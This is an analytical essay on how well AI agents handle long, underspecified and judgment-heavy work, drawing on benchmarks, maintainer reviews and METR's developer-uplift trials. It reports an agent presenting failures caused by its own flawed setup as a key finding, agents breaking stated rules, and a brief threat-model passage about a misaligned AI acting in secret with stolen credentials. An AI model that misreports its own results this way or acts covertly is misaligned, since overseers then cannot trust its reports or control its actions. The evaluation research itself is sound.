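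The computer-use gap had little to do with messiness. The main benchmark, OSWorld, consisted of simple tasks that took people a median of about 112 seconds, according to Epoch AI. In 2025 the best system solved about 42% of them, compared with 73% for people. In OSWorld's own failure analysis, 75% of the failures examined came from inaccurate mouse clicks. An agent that can't click buttons reliably will have a short time horizon even if it plans well.

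Epoch AI also points out that the AI systems of the early 1990s would have had time horizons of hours or days if measured on chess. The measure fails completely for some kinds of work. Agents' scores on questions about a video barely depend on the video's length, and o1's success rate on one set of freelance programming jobs didn't depend significantly on the job's price.

Computer-use benchmarks have since moved to much longer tasks. In June, *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20–24% of tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. No model completed more than 10% of those that take 137 to 163 minutes, and none completed anything longer. Extra computation mostly increased partial progress and led to few additional finished tasks. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, so agents can now do at least this well.

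They also allow a rough test of whether a lagging field catches up on schedule. METR's figures imply a computer-use horizon of about two minutes in March 2025. If that had doubled every four months, it would have reached 27 minutes by June 2026, and even a 45-minute task would have had about a 39% chance of success. If it had doubled every six months, it would have reached 11 minutes, and the chance would have been 23%. The measured success rate of 20–24% covers all tasks shorter than 45 minutes, so progress looks no faster than a doubling every six months. But the new tasks may be harder for their length than the old ones, so this is weak evidence that computer use is behind schedule.

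### What instructions can leave out

Users create one kind of messiness every day by giving underspecified tasks, whose instructions leave out something needed to know what counts as success. Such a task can be clean in every other way. A request for a list of the firm's best customers involves no opponents and no irreversible mistakes, but nobody can do it properly without knowing whether "best" means revenue, profit or number of orders. A task can also be messy but fully specified, like a chess game against a strong opponent.

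Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, distinguish four kinds of missing information: goals, constraints, inputs and context. Suppose a manager asks an assistant to prepare the quarterly report. The goal is missing if the manager doesn't say who will read it or what it should contain. A constraint is missing if the manager doesn't mention a rule against using unaudited figures. An input is missing if there are three spreadsheets and the manager doesn't say which to use. Context is missing if everyone at the firm except the assistant knows that its first quarter ends in April.

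The assistant can ask the manager, infer the answer from evidence, guess, or stop and explain why it can't go on. For instance, it might infer the right format from last quarter's report, or guess that the newest spreadsheet is the one to use. The best response depends on what information is missing. In one of Epoch AI's examples, an email proposes a job and a chat to discuss it. An AI assistant with access to the user's calendar could look up when the user is free, but the calendar doesn't show whether the user wants the job.

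The agents that Kwa and colleagues studied in early 2025 guessed too readily. When a task told them where to find the documentation for a piece of software, they typically guessed at the commands first and read the documentation only after an error. When they didn't know a file's encoding, they tried one encoding after another. The researchers never saw an agent run the standard command that would have identified it.

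### Taking information away

LHAW measures what agents do when something is missing. Pu and colleagues, who work at the data company Scale AI, started with tasks on which agents did reasonably well and deleted one or two pieces of information from each. A language model first split the instructions into pieces and gave each one two scores between 0 and 1. Criticality is how likely the task is to fail without the piece, and guessability is how easily an agent could work it out. The priority for deletion is

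criticality × (1 − guessability)

so a crucial file name that appears nowhere else scores 1, and one that an agent could half guess scores 0.5.

Agents then tried each altered task several times, and Pu and colleagues sorted the tasks by the results. They also discarded alterations that had produced a different but complete task. For example, deleting the age range from a request for all users aged 18 to 34 leaves a complete request for all users. The final set has 285 variants. The agents always failed on 121, had mixed results on 94, and reliably worked out what was missing on 70.

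The tasks come from three benchmarks. MCP-Atlas tests the use of software tools, SWE-Bench Pro tests repairs to real programs, and TheAgentCompany simulates office work at a software firm. Pu and colleagues ran the agents with and without a simulated user, a language model that knew the missing information and answered only questions about it. Some of the results, counting a task as solved if the agent succeeded at least once in three tries:

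| Benchmark and model | Full instructions | Information removed | Removed, with a user to ask | Runs in which the agent asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% |
| MCP-Atlas, GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% |
| MCP-Atlas, Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.2 | 88% | 69% | 91% | 81% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96% | 79% | 79% | 11% |
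| SWE-Bench Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 87% | 73% | 72% | 0% |

Pu and colleagues chose tasks that models could do and then variants on which agents had often failed, which partly explains the size of the first drop. The drop therefore doesn't estimate how much performance a careless user typically loses. The effect of asking is better evidence because it compares the same variants with and without a user. Asking helped a lot on these two benchmarks, but agents rarely recovered all the lost performance, and those that hardly ever asked gained nothing.

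Asking more questions didn't always raise the success rate much. On the simulated office work, GPT-5.2 asked questions in 87% of its runs, but its success rate rose by only 6.5 percentage points. A language model that reviewed the exchanges judged that GPT-5.2 had asked unnecessary questions in 38% of the runs where it asked any, while the two Gemini models had asked too little in 27–31% of theirs.

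Changing how the instructions described the user also changed how often an agent asked questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions over 300 runs when the user was described as present and waiting to answer, but only 124 when the user was described as a busy executive. Its gain in partial credit fell from 25.6 to 16.7 points. So when an agent asks few questions, the reason may be what it assumes about its user more than an inability to notice missing information.

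Opus 4.5 coped surprisingly well with missing context. On MCP-Atlas, it solved 92% of the variants that lacked context, compared with 37–42% of those that lacked a goal, a constraint or an input. But the 92% seems to rest on only about a dozen variants, and deleting a phrase from a prompt removes much less than the years of background that separate an insider from a newcomer.

### Missing goals and missing rules

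*AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) is a larger test with newer models. It has seven versions of each of 48 tasks. One version has complete instructions, and in each of the other six, the goal, the context (including inputs, such as which data source to use) or the constraints are either ambiguous or missing. Huang, Li and colleagues ran two DeepSeek models, two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family and GLM-5.3, each in four scaffolds and three times per version, for a total of 20,160 runs. Each run had a limit of five minutes, so the tasks are short.

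A run succeeds only if it is both complete and compliant. It is complete if the agent produced the required result by the required steps, and compliant if the agent kept to the task's rules.

| Version | Complete | Compliant | Successful | Estimated success with questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
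| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

Agents without a clear goal mostly failed to finish. Some stopped to ask a question, which was good behaviour, but they got no reply and their runs counted as incomplete. To allow for this, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of each run that included a question with the same agent's average on the full version of the task. If an agent asks in 30% of its runs, fails all of those, and succeeds 80% of the time with full instructions, this adjustment raises its estimated success rate by 24 percentage points. It assumes that the user's answer supplies everything missing and that the agent makes full use of it. In LHAW, agents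 did get answers but usually still performed worse than they did with full instructions.

When constraints were missing from the instructions, agents finished tasks as often as ever but broke the rules. The zero in the table overstates the failure, because Huang and colleagues held the agents to rules that nobody had told them about. In a scheduling task, for example, the instructions left out the ban on opening protected information, which a human worker could have obeyed only by luck or unusual caution. The result for ambiguous constraints is more damaging, since the agents had been given some version of the rule and still broke it in more than half their runs.

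Agents asked a question in only about 14% of the runs with incomplete instructions. The scaffold made a big difference, with the same five models asking in 26.6% of runs in NullClaw and 8.5–10.7% in the other three scaffolds. The type of missing information mattered even more. The estimated gains imply that agents asked in roughly a third of runs when the goal was missing, but in only about one in twenty when the rules were. An agent soon gets stuck without a goal, so it has a reason to ask, but it can carry on without a rule and never notice that one is missing. An AI system pursuing its own goal would know that goal, though it might still lack other information.

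Both benchmarks suggest that agents notice missing information more easily than vague information. Pu and colleagues found that phrases like "the file" often led agents to make confident wrong assumptions, while deleting the reference could prompt them to ask. In AM-Bench, a missing goal did more damage than an ambiguous one, but once the user answers questions, the ambiguous goal is estimated to do more damage.

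The change in rankings is the result most relevant to horizons. The two GPT-5.6 models had the highest success rates with full instructions but the lowest averages across the six incomplete versions, at 17.0% and 13.6%. DeepSeek's smaller model had the highest average on those versions, at 24.8%. The order stayed the same in the estimates with questions answered, so asking questions doesn't fully explain the GPT models' low averages. At least on short tasks, the best agent with full instructions isn't necessarily the best when the instructions have gaps.

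Developers can train agents to ask for clarification. The agent trained in *CLEAT* (2026) asked before answering on 85.6% of vague instructions. Across both vague and complete instructions, it correctly judged whether it needed to ask 84% of the time. On long tasks, agents also have to decide when to ask. A question in the first minute barely inconveniences the user, but the same question after a day's work on a wrong assumption may mean starting again. According to *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), the benchmark HiL-Bench penalises agents both for asking too much and for failing to ask a person when they should, but the broader benchmarks for long-running agents don't vary when the clarification arrives.

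## Passing a test and producing work an employer would accept

Even when the instructions are complete, an agent's work can pass every test and still be useless to the person who asked for it. Most benchmark scores come from automatic grading, in which a program scores the work, usually by running software tests. Employers and clients use holistic grading, in which a person looks at the whole result and decides whether they could use it as it stands. Agents do much worse under holistic grading, but it is less clear how much of the difference is their fault, because researchers usually compare an agent's first draft with a person's finished work.

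### A function that passed 26 tests

stdlib-js is a large open-source library of JavaScript code. One request on its list of jobs was for a function that cuts a piece out of a text by counting the characters a reader sees. This is harder than it sounds. Computers store some family emoji as four separate people joined by invisible characters, so a careless function can cut off the children. The instructions were clear, giving the function's name and its three inputs and linking to a related function in the library.

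METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes an attempt by Claude 3.7 Sonnet that passed all 26 tests the human author had written for the job. The reviewers still judged that the project couldn't merge the work into the official version of its code. The agent had written its own function for counting visible characters, although the library already had one. It had also added redundant checks on the inputs and written too few tests, and its documentation and formatting fell short of the project's standards. The reviewers thought a person would need about 15 minutes to fix all this.

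These faults don't show when the function runs, but they matter to the people who maintain the code for years. If a library counts characters in two places, somebody will eventually fix a bug in one and forget the other.

Tests also cover only the cases their author thought of. Another stdlib-js job was to write a function that performs an operation on every item in a list. The agent's version skipped empty slots in the list, and the human's didn't. The instructions didn't mention empty slots, no test included one, and the METR reviewer who compared the two versions wasn't sure which was right.

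### What METR found on real projects in 2025

Both functions came from a set of 18 real jobs, 15 from stdlib-js and three from hypothesis, a tool for testing Python programs. The projects' maintainers had spent between 20 minutes and four hours on each job, with an average of 1.3 hours. METR gave the agent a working copy of the code and the original request but didn't show it the tests, so it couldn't tailor its work to them. The researchers discarded several runs in which the agent found the human's solution online.

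The agent passed all the tests in 38% of its runs, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points. The researchers then read one run for each of 15 jobs. Four of these runs had passed the tests, and none was fit to merge.

| Fault | 11 runs that failed the tests | 4 runs that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests written | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
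| Formatting and similar errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other quality problems, such as wordy or fragile code | 64% | 50% |

The agent did about as well on the central programming problem as its benchmark results would predict. Its time horizon on METR's benchmark was about an hour, and it passed 38% of the time on jobs averaging 1.3 hours. It may have done better than predicted, because the job times are for maintainers and a newcomer would have needed longer. But it fell short on the projects' other requirements. All 15 runs had at least three of the five faults, and the four faults that tests don't check for were about as common in runs that passed the tests as in runs that failed.

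METR estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to make a run fit to merge, or 26 minutes if it had passed the tests. That is about a third of the time the maintainers had spent on the whole job. The estimates are rough because the reviewers were METR's staff, not the projects' maintainers, and the sample was small. Only four runs passed, so the 25% in the table is a single run. Both projects have hundreds of contributors and unusually strict standards. A small firm that wants a script for its own use might have accepted some of these runs.

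### Asking the maintainers

METR (2026) followed up in March with a larger study, in which four maintainers of three well-known Python projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches (proposed code changes). The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025, and each addressed an issue from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems in open-source software. The patches were mostly small. The human solutions to these issues changed about 17 lines on average, compared with more than 500 in the 2025 study.

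The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written a patch. They reviewed it on GitHub, where they normally work, and either accepted it or asked for changes. METR made things slightly easier for the agents by deleting their leftover debugging files and asking the maintainers to overlook missing tests.

It also gave the maintainers 47 patches that people had written and the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. Nearly a third of work that had once been good enough for the real project failed the study's review, presumably because reviewers disagree. Any fair comparison has to allow for this, so METR divides each model's acceptance rate by the human one:

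adjusted rate = share of the model's patches accepted / 0.68

A model with 34% of its patches accepted therefore gets an adjusted rate of 50%.

Averaged over the five models, the adjusted acceptance rate was 24 percentage points below the rate at which patches passed the automatic tests. Without the adjustment for the human control, the gap would have been 35 points. The published figures imply that the models passed the tests on about 56% of the issues, while maintainers accepted their patches on about 21%, or a little over 30% after the adjustment. Maintainers accepted about 37% of the AI patches that had passed the tests, compared with 68% of the human ones.

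Maintainers rejecting good patches over minor details can't explain much of the gap between the models' test scores and the maintainers' judgments. METR also asked the maintainers to rate how close each patch was to being fit to merge, and counted every patch rated above 80% as a success. About 85% of the human patches reached that level, but the models' scores were still only about half their test scores.

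The maintainers' reasons for rejecting a patch included poor style, damage to other parts of the program and failure to fix the original problem. The mix of reasons changed as models improved. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than its predecessor, but it also produced more patches that passed and still didn't work properly. With Claude Opus 4, many patches that would once have failed the tests were rejected only for bad style, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved the style. GPT-5 was considerably worse than the Anthropic models on this point. At least among Anthropic's models, the typical fault became less serious over time.

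It is much less certain that the gap is growing. Acceptance by maintainers rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR included only models that were the best available when released, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of a trend. On one of the three projects, the gap narrowed.

Automatic tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that tests written for a particular fix may reject other fixes that work equally well. In METR's sample, the maintainers looked at failed patches for 27 issues and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid patch.

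The benchmark is also increasingly contaminated, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), so models may have seen the problems or their solutions in training. Contamination probably doesn't explain why maintainers rejected so many patches, since a model that had memorised the human solution would have submitted something the project had already merged. A bigger limitation is that the newest model in the study came out in September 2025, and several generations have followed it.

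### Whole pieces of work

A 17-line patch is a small part of any job. The Remote Labor Index, published in October 2025, instead used 240 complete freelance projects from 23 fields. Its main measure is the automation rate, the share of projects on which an agent's work is good enough for a reasonable client to accept. The best agent's rate was 2.5%, or six of the 240 projects, and GPT-5's was 1.7%.

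According to a reader's comment under Hong, Burnham and Bye's *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026), the work was below professional standard in 45.6% of the failures and incomplete or malformed in 35.7%. The agents tested are now more than a year old. The best agent on JobBench, another test based on professional work, scored 45.9% in May 2026, but JobBench sets different jobs, so the difference between the two scores doesn't measure seven months of progress.

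Epoch AI has tested much newer models on its own staff's work. In February its researcher Anson Ho tried to automate parts of his job, and the models failed every task. Hong and colleagues expanded his experiment into a collection of tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. The models have to find the relevant background, use the tools of the job, and meet the same standards as employees. Each task has a rubric that lists the requirements for acceptable work.

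In October 2026 Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place, each meeting 65% of the rubric items on average. Hong and colleagues warn against reading this as nearly two-thirds of the way to automation. The items that models meet may be the easy ones, and a supervisor would have rejected or sent back every one of these pieces of work.

A little arithmetic shows how a respectable rubric score can go with complete failure. Suppose a task has ten items, all of them necessary, and an agent meets each one with the same probability, independently of the rest. At 65% per item, the chance of meeting all ten is 0.65^10, or about 1.3%. Real rubric items aren't independent, so this is only an illustration, but it also suggests what could happen as models improve:

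| Chance of meeting each item | Chance of meeting all ten |
|---|---|
| 65% | 1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

If agents improved steadily on the separate items, the share of acceptable work would barely rise for a long time and then rise very quickly. A low acceptance rate today is therefore weak evidence that agents will still fail at the same work in two years.

One of Epoch's tasks was to run a pilot experiment on AI models. GPT-6 Astra set the token budget, which limits how much text a model may produce, too low, and 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do, when they were caused by a flaw in its own setup.

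A program checking whether the experiment had run, produced data and ended in a report would probably have passed Astra's work. But the report would have misled anyone who read only its conclusions. Astra had kept to its assignment throughout, so the problem looks more like bad judgment than losing track of the goal.

Fable 5.1 failed in a more ordinary way at designing a graphic. Hong and colleagues gave it many examples of Epoch's house style, but it crammed so much information into its chart that a reader would struggle to find the point. A staff designer produced a clean, simple one. In general, the models did better at well-defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that required picking up a pattern from examples.

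Six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, fell short of the employee standard in Hong's November test. The six included the top two models on Epoch's own index of AI capabilities. But Epoch's way of choosing tasks makes such results more likely. It dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step in their daily work. If Epoch keeps removing tasks once models can do them, models will keep failing the remaining tasks, no matter how much of the institute's work they have taken over.

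### Work that needs judgment

METR has moved in a similar direction. The suite that Kinniment and colleagues used in November 2026 includes some open-ended tasks related to AI research, where a good answer depends on judgment. One task is to design evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful. Even so, Newsroom America reports that METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", so a model can evidently meet the bar without producing a useful design. Models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar."

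There has been progress over the year, but it was measured on too coarse a scale to calculate a doubling time. Matt Putz, who worked on the November study, expects trends on this kind of work to remain difficult to establish. The trend on checkable tasks has been quantified, and it is easy to give it more weight for that reason alone.

Within AI research, some work is easier to check than other work. METR's high rating of Claude Mythos 5.2 on checkable tasks came largely from Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a restricted version of a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. That task can be graded mostly by timing, which can't be used to judge whether a new test of AI systems is worth running.

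In another of the judgment tasks, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR (2026) had included a similar exercise in its September evaluation of Opus 5.5, using a dataset of rated conceptual arguments. A program can compare a model's ratings with those in the dataset, so the grading can be automatic even though each rating is a matter of opinion. The task is hard because the model can't check its answer by running anything.

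This result is relevant to whether the gap will last. Companies find it harder to train models on work that a program can't mark, and the obvious solution is to have a language model mark it. METR argued in 2025 that if models can judge subjective work well enough to train other models on it, the difference between automatic and holistic scores is less likely to be a fundamental barrier. Such a judge would need to be able to tell a good argument from a bad one. Models that still score arguments less well than people do may be poor judges of essays and research plans, though perhaps adequate at spotting missing documentation.

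### The large rewrites

While agents were failing at Epoch's charts, engineers were using them to rebuild large programs. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. The original had about 535,000 lines of code. Sumner produced a Rust version in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Claude.

GitHub's rewrite was larger and took longer. According to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*, published by Engineer's Codex in November 2026, the company rewrote the software that runs its Copilot agent in Rust, producing more than 800,000 lines in about three and a half months. One engineer did most of the work with a team's support, and estimated that the AI cost about $120,000 and that the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

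These were real projects, and the software's owners wanted the results for their own use. By that standard, they are a stronger success than any benchmark score. They also make it hard to believe that agents fail at office work because the jobs are too big.

Unlike most jobs, a rewrite starts with a working example of what the result should do, which is the old program. Anyone unsure how the new version should handle a strange input can check what the old version does with it. Bun's tests are mostly written in the languages that Bun runs, so the same tests work whether Bun itself is written in Zig or Rust. An agent can make a change, run the tests, fix what broke and repeat this thousands of times without asking anyone what they want.

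The Bun project's pace suggests that it relied heavily on such checks. At 500 lines an hour, which is fast for a careful review, a person would need 1,070 hours to read 535,000 lines, and eleven days have only 264 hours. The supervising engineer can't have read every line in that time, so programs or other AI agents must have done most of the checking. That is close to automatic grading, with a person deciding at the end whether to trust it.

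The answer key can't fully explain why the rewrites succeeded, though, because METR's 18 jobs also had good tests and the agent did badly on everything the tests didn't cover. A faithful rewrite would have fewer of these problems, since much of the design and documentation can carry over from the original. But the rewrites also used models a year or more newer, and an engineer was there throughout to correct them. We can't tell from two successes which of these differences mattered most. A better test would be to have the same agents and engineer build a new program of similar size, with no predecessor to copy.

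Some evidence from smaller projects suggests that agents can manage without an answer key. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) describes asking Fable 5.2 to turn a tiny keyboard with a few light-up keys into a games console. Mollick knew of no public instructions for this. The model studied the code of the keyboard's two apps to learn how to change the lights and detect turns of the knob. It then wrote six games, all at the first attempt. It also made a short film from a single vague prompt, and Mollick thought the film was at the level of a human expert.

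The model had no existing program to use as a standard for a good game for that keyboard, but the person judging it would have been happy with many different games. A freelance client or a research institute usually wants one particular thing, for reasons that are often not written down. Agents may therefore do well when a program can check for the right result or when almost any good result will do, but Epoch's tasks met neither condition.

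### Is a single attempt a fair test?

METR acknowledges that human developers seldom get software merged at the first attempt either. They revise a patch in response to a maintainer's requests until it is good enough, whereas the agents in METR's study submitted once and got no feedback. The researchers don't claim that the models were incapable of passing review, and they think better prompting could fix many of the problems with style and project standards.

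The human control doesn't remove the unfairness. All 47 human patches had been merged before, which normally means somebody had reviewed them and the author had dealt with any complaints. The maintainers were comparing finished work with first drafts, and they may have recognised some of the finished work. First drafts by newcomers to the projects would have made a better comparison. The closest example is the contractor whose repair to METR's own code also needed changes. If needing changes counts as failing, plenty of competent newcomers would fail too.

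Feedback helps. METR notes that many of the faults in the 2025 runs might take only a sentence of feedback to correct, such as a reminder that the documentation is missing. In a more recent example, Mollick asked Fable 5.2 to recreate a famously difficult literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, but to make it fun. The first version was an accurate but joyless fifteen-week course with tests. After he complained, the model produced a childish game about ringing bells, and it needed more comments to get the site right. It had also interpreted poems confidently without considering what Auden had said about them. Each repair took the model minutes, and Mollick thinks the result would have taken people months.

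But Fable 5.2 hadn't flagged any of these problems itself, even though it had set up some agents to critique every word and others to check the claims against the sources. Mollick found no major factual errors in the result, but it took a person to recognize that the first site was dull. Mollick isn't sure whether to blame the model, his own instructions or a difference in taste.

In METR's 2025 study, the prompt asked the agent to run any formatting checks that the project provided, but three of the four runs that passed the tests still had formatting or similar errors. A lack of feedback doesn't explain those errors, though today's agents may well be more careful than the study's early-2025 model, which ran in a basic scaffold.

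Whether one attempt is a fair test depends on what the result is for. It understates how useful an agent would be to someone willing to review its work, though the reviewer's time must then be counted too. It is a fairer measure of what an agent can do when nobody is checking. In Epoch's pilot experiment, a supervisor could have corrected Astra with one sentence asking why 22% of the runs were blank, but somebody would first have had to look at the runs.

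An AI system pursuing a goal that its developers didn't intend could hardly ask them to review its work. Many of the faults that kept patches from being merged wouldn't matter to it, since a program written to run once in secret needs no documentation. Mistaking a flaw in its own setup for a fact about the world would matter much more, because the system would then plan around something false. How soon it discovered the mistake would depend on the task. It would find out immediately if a stolen password didn't work, but it could be wrong for months about what would win somebody's trust.

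## Field studies of developers who use AI tools

Programmers who use AI agents at work usually spend time checking the results. Uplift is the change in a person's speed or output caused by using AI tools. If a job takes a programmer ten hours alone and eight hours with an agent, the agent has cut the time by 20%.

A task horizon describes what an agent can finish by itself. Uplift depends just as much on the person, who picks the tasks, decides which parts to hand over, corrects the agent when it goes wrong, and fixes or discards its output. It also depends on how fast that person would have worked without help.

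A simplified calculation shows how far apart the two measures can be. Suppose a person would need time T to do a job by hand. Writing instructions for an agent and checking its work takes time c, and the result is usable with probability p. If it isn't usable, the person does the job by hand after all. The expected time with the agent is then

c + (1 − p)T

which is less than T only if p is greater than c / T.

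An agent can slow one developer down and speed another up even if it is equally capable, coherent and reliable for both. Suppose it succeeds one time in four, and the developer does the job by hand when it fails. A maintainer who could do the job alone in 60 minutes, and who spends 25 minutes on instructions and checking, would take 70 minutes on average with the agent, ten more than alone. A newcomer who would need 300 minutes alone, and who spends 50 minutes on instructions and checking, would take 275 minutes on average, 25 fewer than alone.

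### METR's trial of early 2025

The best-known measurement of how AI tools affect developers' productivity found that the tools reduced it. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomized trial that METR ran with 16 experienced developers, who completed 246 real tasks in open-source projects they already worked on. On average, they had contributed to their project for five years, and the projects had 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

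Each developer listed bug reports, feature requests and other jobs that the project needed anyway, splitting up anything likely to take more than two hours. They forecast how long each task would take with AI and without it. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI for each task. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool they liked, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

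Listing the tasks before the coin flip avoids a problem with studies that count output. An AI tool can lead a developer to write longer code, or to split one change into three, which raises the count without getting more done. The developers also sent their work through the project's normal review and counted the time they spent on corrections. A draft that passed its tests but fell short of the project's standards therefore added to the time they recorded.

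Becker and colleagues measured the change in completion time:

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI forbidden) − 1

The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The raw averages differed by 34%, but random assignment happened to put slightly harder tasks in the AI group, judging by the developers' own forecasts. The 19% estimate adjusts for that difference.

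The trial's sixteen developers are a small sample from one unusual kind of work. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a re-analysis on LessWrong, models what would happen if uplift varied between trials as much as effects do in medicine and economics. Repeat trials with the same tools could then show developers taking anywhere from 55% less time to 193% more. The re-analysis estimates a 66–79% probability of a slowdown. The trial is good evidence about these developers on these projects, but much weaker evidence about programmers in general.

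### Why the tools slowed people down

METR's researchers watched 143 hours of screen recordings and labelled the developers' activity about every ten seconds. When developers could use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for output, reviewing it and sitting idle.

The researchers then examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found support for five:

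- Developers were too optimistic about AI. Nobody had to use it, so a developer who noticed the slowdown could have stopped.
- They knew their projects very well, which left less for AI to add. The slowdown was larger on tasks where they rated themselves as close to expert.
- The projects were large and complicated, and developers said the tools coped badly with that. One tool began editing unrelated parts of a file.
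- The output was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and more than half said they often had to make major changes to AI-written code.
- The tools lacked context. One developer described a line of code that had to stay because of an odd case of backward compatibility, which the model had no way to know about.

The same developer could find AI very useful on one task and useless on another. One developer using Git hooks (scripts that run automatically at certain points in a project's workflow) for the first time thought the job would have taken three hours longer without AI. Another said of maintaining a specialised part of the code that "there is no way agent mode can do better than me."

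Becker and colleagues found evidence against six explanations for the slowdown. The developers mostly used the best models of the time. Unfamiliar software wasn't the cause, since those who used similar editors with and without AI were still 24% slower with it. Cheating was rare, and neither dropped tasks nor other ways of measuring time or analysing the data made much difference.

The evidence on the other ten explanations was mixed or missing. Some developers said that being in an experiment had made them overuse AI. Developers also wrote 47% more code per forecast hour when they had AI, so they may have been doing more than the task required. But those who reported doing more were slowed less than the others, which counts against this as the cause. The researchers warn that the trial is too small to settle any one explanation.

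### Feeling faster

Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterward, they believed it had cut their time by 20%. A task that would take 100 minutes without AI actually took about 119 minutes with it, but the developers would have thought it took about 80. The outside experts METR asked overestimated the saving even more, with 34 economists predicting 39% and 54 machine learning experts predicting 38%.

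The developers were reasonably good at judging how long tasks would take. Their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, both with and without AI. But they misjudged how much difference AI made, which is hard to learn from experience because nobody does the same task both ways. Some developers also said that working with AI took less effort, which may have made the time feel shorter.

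Surveys are therefore hard to interpret. In May 2026 METR published a survey of 349 technical workers, whose median estimate was that AI tools had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR sees reasons to doubt that the change is that large. The developers in the 2025 trial were just as sure that AI had made them more productive, when it had slowed them down. The tools had improved a great deal since early 2025, though, and the workers surveyed may well have been right that they were more productive.

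### The follow-up and its missing tasks

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, of whom ten had taken part in the first and 47 were new. They worked on more than 800 tasks across 143 projects, some of them smaller and younger than those in the first trial. By then many programmers had taken up agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can edit files and run commands by themselves. In February METR (2026) published these estimates:

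| Group | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original developers, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning developers, later trial | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers, later trial | −4% | −15% to +9% |

AI appeared to have gone from slowing the original developers down to speeding them up, though both of the later intervals include zero. But METR called the new data an unreliable signal. It thinks developers were probably faster with AI by early 2026 than a year before, but that the trial provides only very weak evidence of how much faster.

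The main problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join because random assignment would have barred them from using AI on half their tasks. Of those who joined, 30–50% said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting any task that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave developers less reason to accept the restriction.

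Holding back tasks can hide a speedup. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take an hour by hand. With AI, six take 57 minutes each and four take 15 minutes each.

| Tasks the developer submits | Time by hand | Time with AI | Measured saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 600 minutes | 402 minutes | 33% |
| All but three of the quick ones | 420 minutes | 357 minutes | 15% |
| Only the six slow ones | 360 minutes | 342 minutes | 5% |

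Random assignment makes the comparison fair for the tasks in the trial, but it can't account for tasks that never entered it.

Some developers were also less likely to finish a task if it was randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of these tasks. If developers abandon the slowest tasks, the remaining ones make working without AI look faster than it is. Task times were also hard to measure, because a developer who starts an agent on one task and works on another while it runs can't easily say how long either took.

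METR concludes that its estimates are probably a lower bound on the true speedup. That seems right, but how much larger the true speedup is remains uncertain, because developers held back the tasks on which they expected AI to help most, and such expectations were badly wrong in the first trial.

METR's public data allow a partial check. Across all the tasks in the second trial, AI saved about 6% of the time. On tasks where developers had predicted a saving of at least an hour, it saved 12%, compared with 5% on the rest. Their expectations therefore seem to contain some information, though much less than the developers believed. (The one-hour cutoff came from trying several and favouring a large contrast, so 12% may be a little flattering.)

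Time savings also varied between developers, with the largest estimated at 25%. The overall figure rises to about 20% under a deliberately generous guess about the missing half of the tasks and developers, based on the largest savings in the data, but nobody can check that guess. Cutting a job from 20 hours to two saves 90% of the time, far more than the average for any group of submitted tasks.

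### Which tasks should count

The developer with the 20-hour job might never have attempted it before AI. People change what they work on when some kinds of work take less time, so METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) distinguishes three measures of uplift. Uplift on old tasks is the time saved on the work people did before they had AI. Uplift on new tasks is the time saved on the work they choose now. Uplift in value is how much more their work is worth.

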